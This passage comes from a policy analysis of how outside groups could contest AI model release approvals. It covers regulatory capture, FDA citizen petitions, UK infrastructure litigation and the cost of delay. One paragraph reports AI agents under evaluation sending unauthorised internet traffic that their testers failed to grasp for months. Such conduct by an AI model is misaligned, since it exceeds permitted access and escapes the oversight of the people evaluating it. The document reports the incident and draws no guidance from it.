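With no challengers, the profit is $80 million. A 20 per cent chance of a successful challenge reduces it to $60 million, so capture is still profitable. Capture becomes unprofitable only when the chance exceeds 80 per cent, which no charity could promise. A penalty for deceiving the regulator would be a stronger deterrent. If a successful challenge also exposed the deception and cost the developer $300 million, a 20 per cent chance would eliminate the profit.

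The developer might also buy off the group. If that cost $5 million and removed all risk of a challenge, the developer would keep $75 million, more than it would expect to keep if it risked a challenge. But if ten groups could challenge, paying them all would cost $50 million and no longer be worthwhile. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want the role to be contestable, meaning that other groups can step in if the first one becomes too friendly with the firm.

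### Would the argument hold for AI?

Ayres and Braithwaite called their case "purely theoretical" and invited others to find out where it holds. For Model M, the most doubtful part is the group's access to information. A charity without cleared representatives would not see everything the regulator saw, and the need for clearances would also make it harder for another group to replace it. Braithwaite had seen contestability work in Australia in the early 1980s. The national federation of consumer groups accepted seats on only about 50 product-standards committees at a time, but it could ask for other committees' papers and join them if it saw a problem. A group cannot join a case that easily when its expert first needs months of background checks. Several organisations should therefore share the pool of cleared experts, and no single one should control it.

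The argument also assumes that groups with many supporters and little money can act effectively. Mancur Olson's theory predicts that they usually can't. But Moss and Carpenter cite Gunnar Trumbull's case studies, in which consumers organised more often than the theory suggests and gained influence because the public saw them as legitimate. They also cite Daniel Schwarcz's finding that consumer representatives do best when they have a clear common purpose, expertise and public legitimacy. The charity has a clear purpose but would have to hire most of its technical expertise.

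The most serious risk is that the groups come to serve private interests. *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of Ayres and Braithwaite's proposals, argues that the two men underestimate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence. Evidence from medicine offers some support for this. In 2017 Matthew McCoy and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that at least 83 per cent of 104 large American patient organisations took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. The money need not change what a group says, because a company can fund people who already agree with it.

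AI companies already fund advocacy on both sides of the debate over AI rules. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards. If a group funded by an AI company challenged a rival's model, a board would want to know about the funding, even if the objection was sound.

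Other industries could use the same rights. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens the income of many established groups, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, and that they too might try to get a central regulator to serve their interests. A professional association could object to Model M on safety grounds when its real worry is competition.

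### Citizen petitions against generic drugs

Drug companies have used citizen petitions to the FDA to delay competition. A company whose patent is about to expire can file one arguing that cheaper copies of its drug would be unsafe or not work the same way. Each extra month without competition may be worth far more than the petition costs.

Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti's *Citizen Petitions: Long, Late-Filed, and At-Last Denied* (2016) examined petitions from 2011 to 2015 that could have delayed generic drugs or similar products. It found that brand-name companies had filed 92 per cent of them and that the FDA had granted only 8 per cent. Robin Feldman and colleagues (2017) found that petitions that could delay a generic made up almost a fifth of all citizen petitions to the FDA in some years. Companies filed about 40 per cent of these in the last year before the FDA approved the generic.

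ViroPharma's campaign over Vancocin, an antibiotic for a dangerous gut infection, was unusually persistent. According to the Federal Trade Commission, the company made 43 filings with the FDA from 2006 and brought three court cases to hold off generic versions. In April 2012 the FDA rejected the company's petition and approved three generics on the same day. The commission sued the company in 2017, but an appeals court ruled in 2019 that it could not bring that type of lawsuit over conduct that had ended years before. The courts never decided whether the petitions were an abuse.

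These figures do not show how much delay the petitions caused. A rejected petition may have raised an honest question, and some brand-name companies have pointed out real difficulties in copying complex drugs. The FDA has told Congress that petitions have delayed only a few generic approvals since the 2007 law that restricted such delays. That law also requires petitioners to certify that they have disclosed unfavourable information, and to state when they learned of the facts they rely on and who is paying them. The FDA may reject a petition outright if its main purpose is delay and it does not on its face raise a valid issue.

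Nevertheless, the companies used the procedure far more than the public did, because each had a large stake in a single decision. This complicates Ayres and Braithwaite's suggestion that a regulated firm's competitors might sometimes be the best guards against capture. A competitor has the knowledge and money to challenge a decision, but it profits from the delay even if its challenge fails. The rival in Model M's case might also profit this way, and it could probably get into court more easily than the charity.

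### Evidence of industry influence on AI policy

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, mostly in the United States. They asked which forms of industry influence mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence through academia in 10 and control over information in 9. One expert described how companies draw officials into technical details, where the companies know far more. Others described companies offering their own voluntary safety policies as a model for the law.

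Most of the experts did not think that the industry had captured American AI policy, though many were concerned about its influence. They mainly feared that rules would be weak or absent. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought this was irrelevant given that training a model already cost a billion dollars. The interviews were few and anonymous, and excluded current employees of the main developers, so they are better evidence of how the industry influences policy than of how much it does.

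In early 2025 the Trump administration moved towards the outcome the experts feared when it cancelled the previous administration's AI safety order. But in 2026 it began to vet models and restrict their release. This makes the neglected question of competition more important, because a government that controls releases can favour one developer over another.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for capture in public comments. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and used language models to extract the sources each one cited. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The researchers found little sign that public comments alone let industry control what regulators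 know. But they didn't measure which evidence persuaded officials, and companies may not need to put their best evidence in a public comment if they can present it in a private meeting.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell asked whether the approval regulation used for drugs would suit AI. They defined approval regulation as a system in which a company must carry out a minimum set of experiments and the government bases its licensing decision at least partly on the results. They argued that the product is hard to define when developers keep modifying a model, and that nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms. They also noted that the danger can spread beyond the user and that many different firms may help to build and adapt one system. They advised governments to learn from other kinds of AI regulation and improve testing first, but did not reject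 the idea.

Some of these concerns proved justified in 2026. Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards before officials allowed the model back, so it is unclear exactly what they had approved. The government also began to control releases before it set a public standard for the experiments. The FDA, by contrast, can compare a company's trials with published requirements, which makes special treatment easier to detect.

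### Who saw the American framework

On 4 August 2026, officials met at the White House with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, to discuss the framework for reviewing AI models, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会* (2026), a Chinese business news report by 第一财经. Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reported that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its partners warned in their September letter to the President that this could put those companies at a disadvantage, "enable regulatory capture" and entrench the largest developers.

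A company that knows how the government will judge its model can prepare for the review, while a smaller competitor has to guess. The harm to open-model developers is less clear. Meta and Nvidia have both released open-weight models, so the meeting did not entirely exclude open-model developers, and the framework reportedly exempts open-weight models. A small company with a powerful closed model has the strongest complaint.

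None of this yet proves capture. Companies may have shaped the framework to suit themselves, or officials may simply have consulted the firms whose models they most wanted to test. To tell which happened, outsiders would need the drafts, the companies' comments on them and the final text, and the government has published none of these.

Political favouritism is a separate worry. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, Frazier (2026) objected that the June order restricted Anthropic's models even though other developers offered models with advanced cyber abilities. He argued that if those abilities justified the order, the government should have sent similar letters to the other companies. Officials might answer that only Fable had a reported flaw of that kind, but they did not publish enough information for anyone to check this.

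PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) cites a Politico report that companies hesitated to press the White House for answers in case it imposed export controls on them too. That is almost the reverse of capture, since the companies feared the government. But frightened companies may also offer favours in return for lenient treatment, which a government able to punish its critics can also grant to its allies. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish such a bargain from ordinary lobbying.

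### Four safeguards compared

Disclosing contacts is the least burdensome safeguard. The regulator could publish the date, participants and subject of every meeting, call or substantive message with a developer within two days, and keep the documents in the restricted file. The FDA's incomplete records of its contacts with Biogen over Aduhelm show why the regulator should log each contact when it happens. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* draws a similar lesson from tobacco, drugs and oil, and recommends binding rules for dealings between government and industry. Challengers can't distinguish advice from pressure using a log alone, but they can use it to work out which documents to ask for. The log should also cover contacts with the White House, which may put pressure on the regulator.

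A funded public advocate would have a reason to read the log and could challenge a weak approval even when no charity had the money to do so. A disclosure rule alone would not achieve this. But anyone seeking influence would have only one advocate to win over, so charities should keep their own right to object. Both the charities and the advocate's experts should disclose payments from AI companies. Ayres and Braithwaite mention a more radical way to allocate public money, in which every citizen would receive a voucher to give to a group of their choice. An official would find it hard to manipulate this funding, though well-known groups might attract most of it regardless of what they knew about AI.

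Rules against abuse by rivals matter most where an objection automatically delays a release. An AI regulator could copy the FDA's certification requirement and make rivals disclose who is paying for their objection and when they learned of the facts. It could also accept a rival's evidence without giving the rival a right to delay the release. For example, if the rival had removed the safeguards from a similar model, it could send its results to the board, which would decide whether they justified a delay. The rule would have to cover groups acting for the rival, or the rival would pay one of them to file the objection. Congress should not exclude rivals altogether, because they may be the only outsiders who recognise a bad test.

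Separating the people who test a model from those who decide on its approval is a safeguard within the regulator that does not depend on anyone objecting. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave its regulatory role to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. American AI testing has a similar conflict today, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes exports of American AI. The statement of reasons for Model M has a simpler flaw, in that the head of biological testing also made the decision and so judged whether their own test was adequate. If the testers had to publish their findings and an official in another office had to make the decision, a developer would need to influence both offices.

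Economists have made this case for dividing power among regulators, but McCarty's work suggests that if a government splits scarce experts between two offices, each may know less and rely more on the industry. For AI, it would be better to keep the technical staff together in a testing body and give the decision to a small separate office that can send a test back but can't rewrite the results. The two offices should also report to different superiors, or one political appointee could still pressure both.

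## The cost of delay and the designs proposed for AI

Outside challenges take time. If a board holds back Model M's weights while it considers the charity's objection, the developer loses sales and users wait, even if the objection turns out to be wrong. Opponents of these challenges argue that such losses outweigh the benefit of catching the few mistakes that challengers find.

### The case against outside challenge

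The best figures on the cost of delay come from British infrastructure. In England and Wales, people can go to court to contest a minister's approval of a power station, motorway or other major project. The barrister Lord Banner (2024) examined these cases for the government in *Independent review into legal challenges against Nationally Significant Infrastructure Projects*. National Highways, the public company that runs England's main roads, had calculated that legal challenges added between £66 million and £121 million to the cost of each affected scheme, because builders had booked workers and materials they could not cancel and prices rose while they waited. National Highways had an interest in reducing the number of lawsuits, but nobody disputes that such costs exist.

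Pausing the release of Model M's weights need not do so much harm, because the model would already be available online and most customers could keep using it there. The pause would mainly hurt people who need their own copy, such as a hospital that isn't allowed to send patient records to another company, or researchers who want to modify the model.

Challengers do not pay for the delay they cause. In British environmental cases, a losing claimant usually pays at most £5,000 of the other side's legal costs, or £10,000 if the claimant is an organisation. Banner had little doubt that these caps had encouraged challenges, but recommended keeping them because the Aarhus Convention forbids making such cases prohibitively expensive. A developer, likewise, would not pay for most of the harm from a wrong approval. The charity would never object if it first had to guarantee the developer's losses.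 It would be fairer to make challengers pay only for hopeless or dishonest objections, and to dismiss those within days.

American regulators also can't make foreign developers wait. Rasser's (2026) *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, in the defence publication War on the Rocks, argued that every unpredictable interruption pushes customers towards cheaper Chinese models that are nearly as capable. Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, pointed out that no US authority can recall Chinese models whose weights are already public.

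Both writers were criticising the sudden loss of a model already in use. Rasser supports a mandatory 30-day review before release, partly because companies can plan for a delay they know about in advance. A short pause before the release of Model M's weights resembles that review more than it resembles the June shutdown, because nobody has built anything on the weights yet. It would still give foreign rivals some time to catch up. American rivals would gain less, because the same rule would apply to their own releases. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in September 2026 the heads of the largest AI laboratories said publicly that AI was improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone.

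The last argument is that courts and hearings rarely make decisions more accurate. By May 2024, people had brought 30 challenges to British infrastructure approvals under the Planning Act 2008. Only four had succeeded, two of them by agreement, and a few were still undecided. In the United States, *Recommendations to Improve the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Licensing and Approval Process* (Burdick, Wagner and Gehin, 2023) reviewed 13 of the hearings that the NRC must hold even if nobody objects. None changed the staff's findings, although two led to extra licence conditions, mainly because of the Fukushima accident. The report recommended abolishing these hearings. It came from Idaho National Laboratory, which develops nuclear technology for the Energy Department.

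But nobody at those hearings opposed the licence, so we can learn little from the results about what an opponent with evidence could achieve. The British cases did have opponents, and judges found at least one ground worth hearing in 19 of the 27 cases that had reached a decision on permission. Judges in such cases decide whether the approval was lawful, so a lawful approval can stand even if it was a mistake. The count also leaves out anything officials did to avoid being sued. Some people told Banner that fear of litigation made officials and developers study environmental effects too cautiously. They saw this as a drawback, but an AI regulator that repeated a weak test for fear of a lawsuit might find a real danger.

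### How much delay challenges have caused

Challengers went to court over roughly 22 per cent of the 135 British infrastructure decisions that Banner considered. In cases since 2020, the High Court took an average of 40 weeks to give judgment after a full hearing, and the Court of Appeal took another 33 weeks if the case went that far. The Ministry of Justice's *Judicial Review Reforms Beyond Nationally Significant Infrastructure* (2026) puts the average for a whole challenge at about 16 months.

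The construction delay may be longer or shorter than the lawsuit. Some environmental surveys are possible only in certain seasons, so a case that takes a month longer than expected might delay a project by most of a year. Banner therefore thought that shortening a case by even two months could bring significant benefits, and that developers would benefit from knowing how long a case would take.

Lawsuits are only one source of delay, and probably not the largest. When the government asked for views on Banner's proposals, some respondents saw no clear evidence of a systemic problem. Many, including supporters of reform, said that changes elsewhere in the planning system would save more time. In *Getting Britain Building* (2026), the UK government expects the planning law of 2025 to speed up major projects by 12 months on average, and the changes to court procedure to save up to six months.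 The court changes save time only on projects that are challenged, so if 22 per cent are, the average saving across all projects is at most 1.3 months.

In American nuclear licensing, the hearings that Burdick and colleagues studied each added four to seven months. They started only after staff had finished reviewing the application, so every week of hearings delayed the licence. In 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved hearings to the early stages of the review.

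Burdick and colleagues estimated that a contested hearing could delay a licence by a year or more. Their example is Turkey Point in Florida, where opponents objected to a plan to inject waste water underground. NRC staff finished their safety review in November 2016, and the licensing board ruled on the objection in July 2017. The NRC did not issue the licences until April 2018, because consultations and a hurricane had held up the mandatory hearing. The contested case did not delay the licences in the end, though it might have if everything else had gone smoothly.

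These months were few compared with the delays and cancellations that followed licensing. The NRC issued combined construction and operating licences for eight of the projects in the Idaho study, and only one, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, has produced working reactors. They started up about seven years late, after design and construction problems and the bankruptcy of their supplier, Westinghouse. Owners abandoned or shelved the other projects mostly because the reactors cost too much or the electricity was no longer worth enough.

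Much of the delay that hearings cause comes from how agencies run them. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) lists unprepared applicants and regulatory requirements among the causes of long reviews, and traces many of the slowest steps to procedures the NRC chose. The NRC acknowledged in its March 2026 proposal that its hearing timetable was not binding and that it had often granted extensions for ordinary reasons, such as lawyers being busy with other cases. Some of the extra litigation began with applicants, because opponents filed new objections when applications changed. The agency expected its proposal to save the public, industry and government a total of $51.7 million over five years, a small sum in an industry where one reactor costs billions.

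Uncertainty about how long a hearing will last can do more damage than the hearing. The owner of the San Onofre nuclear plant closed it within a month of a ruling that could have led to a hearing of unknown length. An AI regulator should therefore start hearings early and set a deadline for finishing them.

### The case for outside challenge

If a regulator wrongly approves the release of downloadable weights, the mistake can't be undone. For this reason, Maldonado, who mostly wants to protect developers from sudden shutdowns, agrees that any required evaluation of open-weight models should happen before publication. The developer's best answer is that holding back Model M achieves nothing if equally capable weights are already available. Maldonado suggests a similar test for shutdowns, in which officials would have to show that people could not get the same capability from an open or foreign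 model. A board could check the developer's claim by running the 200 test questions on the best models that anyone can already download.

People exposed to the risk also have few other ways to influence the decision. They can vote, but an election will not stop a release that is two weeks away. They could sue the developer after an epidemic, but only if investigators traced it to the model and the developer could pay. The regulator is supposed to act for them, but it hears from the developer far more often. Opponents can fairly reply that nobody elected the charity either, and that it may speak mainly for its donors. That is a good reason to deny the charity a veto, but a weaker reason to deny it an answer from someone other than the officials it is criticising.

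Outsiders sometimes know things that the regulator does not. The government learned of the flaw in Fable's safeguards from researchers at Amazon, whose chief executive took their findings to the Treasury Secretary. Rasser objects that decisions should not depend on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number". In effect, outsiders can already challenge decisions in the American system, but only if they can reach the cabinet. A public procedure would let the charity submit the same kind of evidence and let the developer see and answer it.

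Outsiders usually know much less about a model than its developer's own testers, and developers may raise this as an objection, but testers can also miss important evidence. In May 2026 OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised internet traffic from AI agents that the company was evaluating. Although they had full access to the system, they did not understand the traffic's significance until an audit in July. An outsider might not have been quicker, but the delay suggests that 30 days may be too short for one group of testers to find everything that matters.

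### The break-even point for Model M

Whether a pause is worth its cost depends on how likely the objection is to be right and how much harm it would prevent. A pause of *d* days is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > *c* × *d*.

The longest worthwhile pause is *pH*/*c* days, where *p* is the chance that a proper test would lead the regulator to refuse approval, *H* is the expected harm that a refusal would avoid, and *c* is the loss from each day of waiting.

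In the invented example used earlier, *H* is $13 billion, for 1,000 expected deaths, and delay costs the developer $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. If users lose another $2.6 million a day, *c* is $4 million. For *p*, the British success rate of 4 in 30 is a rough starting point.

| Harm that a refusal would avoid | Chance of being right that justifies a 30-day pause | Longest pause justified by a 4 in 30 chance |
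|---|---|---|
| $13 billion | 0.9% | 433 days |
| $1.3 billion | 9% | 43 days |
| $130 million | 92% | 4 days |

At a 4 in 30 chance, a 30-day pause breaks even when the harm avoided is $900 million. That corresponds to about 69 expected deaths, or a 1 in 14,000 chance of the epidemic instead of 1 in 1,000. The pause would still be worthwhile if the charity had overestimated the danger tenfold, or if other models already accounted for nine-tenths of it, but not if the charity had overestimated it a hundredfold, which is possible.

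The British rate may be too low for this objection, because the flaw appears in the regulator's own statement of reasons. It may also be too high, because a challenger can win on a legal point even when the project is harmless. The daily cost is also uncertain, and could jump if the pause made the developer miss a major customer's deadline. Given this uncertainty, a short pause with a fixed end is safer than one that lasts until the dispute is resolved, because even if the estimate of harm is far too high, the most anyone loses is 30 days.

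The result is different for online access, because the developer can switch the model off if the challenge succeeds. A pause therefore avoids only the harm that would have occurred while the board was deciding. Harm of $13 billion spread evenly over ten years is about $3.6 million a day. Even if online access were as dangerous as releasing the weights, and the objection were certain to be right, a pause would cost at least $4 million a day to avoid $3.6 million a day of harm. On these figures, the board should leave the model running while it hears the case.

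### Who could challenge what under current proposals

Most American proposals of 2026 respond to the shutdown of Fable and Mythos, so they concentrate on protecting companies from the government. The Center for American Progress would require the government to disclose any restriction on a model, and would allow courts to review the restriction and perhaps Congress to override it. It describes the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with some of these issues. Maldonado proposes that a company facing a shutdown get written notice, time to fix the problem, and an appeal.

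Rasser's plan is the most detailed. Congress would create an independent agency that reviewed models for 30 days before release and published unclassified findings. If someone reported an acute threat, the agency would check the claim within 72 hours and could order a temporary remedy, such as a patch or narrower access. The order would lapse unless the agency justified it in writing within 30 days. Courts could review these restrictions. To limit capture, the agency's leaders would serve fixed terms, and Congress would fund it from taxes instead of industry fees.

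An outside challenger could use the agency's published findings, but Rasser does not propose a right to contest them. Letting established health and security groups appeal a finding that a model is safe would be a small change, but the rule on missed deadlines would have to work differently for them. Letting a restriction lapse when the government misses a deadline protects the developer from official delay. If an outside group's objection to downloadable weights lapsed in the same way, the regulator could defeat it by being slow.

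The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before releasing their most advanced models. Releasing one without taking part would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. As introduced, the bill does not require models to pass the tests, so the department would make no approval decision that a charity could appeal against.

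Mark and Scher examine which lawsuits by developers could defeat a licensing law. They think the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. Even if it does apply, they expect courts to accept a licensing scheme with proper procedural safeguards. Those safeguards also matter for outside challenges. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-censorship law partly because it did not ensure a prompt court decision. A developer could make a similar argument against an open-ended pause on publishing its weights, which is another reason to keep the pause short and let the developer go to court quickly.

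Rosenbacke and colleagues come closest to letting someone contest a decision to release a model. They observe that outsiders can currently ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. They would place an independent supervisor inside each laboratory, paid from a common fund, with the power to block the release of models above a set level of capability. The laboratory would have a fast right of appeal. A reviewer would also examine the supervisor's decisions not to act, which is unusual and useful because there would otherwise be no decision to appeal when a supervisor is too lenient. But the scheme would begin as a contract from which a laboratory could withdraw, and members of the public could not start a review.

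| Proposal | Who could contest a restriction | Who could contest an approval |
|---|---|---|
| Center for American Progress | People with access to the courts; Congress could also override it | No route proposed |
| Rasser | The developer, in court | No route proposed, but the agency would publish its findings |
| Maldonado | The developer, through an appeal | No route proposed |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No special route | Nobody, because there is no approval decision |
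| Mark and Scher | The developer, on constitutional or procedural grounds | Outside the paper's main concern |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | The laboratory, through a fast appeal | The supervisor could block a release; a reviewer would check decisions not to act |

Any of these schemes would need far more staff than the government has now. According to Rasser, CAISI has about 30 employees and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a properly equipped centre would need about $84 million a year, which is what a 21-day delay to Model M would cost on the figures above.

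### A combined procedure for Model M

The timetable below covers the release of Model M's weights and assumes that Congress has passed a licensing law. It borrows one feature from a UK government plan for infrastructure projects. Under that plan, ministers could publish a draft decision, receive legal challenges to it and correct any faults before making the decision final. Courts would then refuse to hear complaints that nobody had raised in time.

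| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Every year | The regulator takes public comments on its test questions, methods and thresholds. |
| Day 0 | After several months of online access, the developer applies to release the weights. The regulator announces the application and logs its contacts with the developer. |
| Day 16 | The testing body publishes a summary of its results. Cleared representatives start reading the secret evidence. |
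| Day 20 | An expert panel holds a hearing and votes. If it votes against release, the timetable stops for up to 60 days while the testers fill the gap. |
| Day 30 | A separate office publishes a draft decision with reasons, any dissent and a list of withheld records. |
| Day 44 | The period for objections ends. If nobody has objected, the approval takes effect. |
| Day 49 | The board dismisses weak objections. If any remain, the weights stay on hold. |
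| Day 74 | The board rules. It can approve the release, refuse it or add conditions. |
| Day 81 | If the board has approved the release and no court has suspended the approval, the developer may release the weights. |

The regulator could accept the charity's objection immediately and repeat the test without safeguards, which might settle the matter well before day 74. If it defended the test instead, the board could order the repeat. The rival developer could submit evidence, but only the charity, a state health department or the public advocate could trigger the hold.

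An objection that survived the first check would normally delay the release by up to 37 days, at a cost of $148 million. If refusing approval would avoid $1.3 billion of harm, the delay is worthwhile when the objection has at least an 11 per cent chance of being right. That threshold is slightly below the British success rate. Every developer would also have to wait 14 days after the draft decision, but could offset this by applying two weeks earlier.

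The British rule against late complaints needs an exception here. Some people who had challenged infrastructure projects told Banner that important evidence often appeared late in the process or after it had closed. The charity should lose the right to raise a point only if it could have found it in the material it was allowed to see. If the regulator handed over evidence late, the board could extend the hold once, by 14 days, so that the regulator would gain nothing by stalling. The delay could then reach 51 days and cost $204 million. On the same estimate of harm, the objection would need about a 16 per cent chance of being right to justify the delay.

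The board's quick check on day 49 will sometimes reject good objections. In Britain, the Court of Appeal revived about half of the infrastructure cases that High Court judges had stopped after a short hearing. A challenger whose objection fails the check should be able to ask a second panel of the board to review it within two days.

The weakest point of the procedure is the week between the board's ruling and the release. A developer that is refused approval can sue immediately, but if the board approves the release, the charity has seven days to persuade a federal court that a small chance of an epidemic injures its members, and the court may well refuse to hear the case. The court would probably hear the rival's case, but the rival might settle. If both challenges ended this way, the board would have the final say over approvals, though not over refusals. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a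 President who wanted the weights released might also be able to replace the board's members before day 74.
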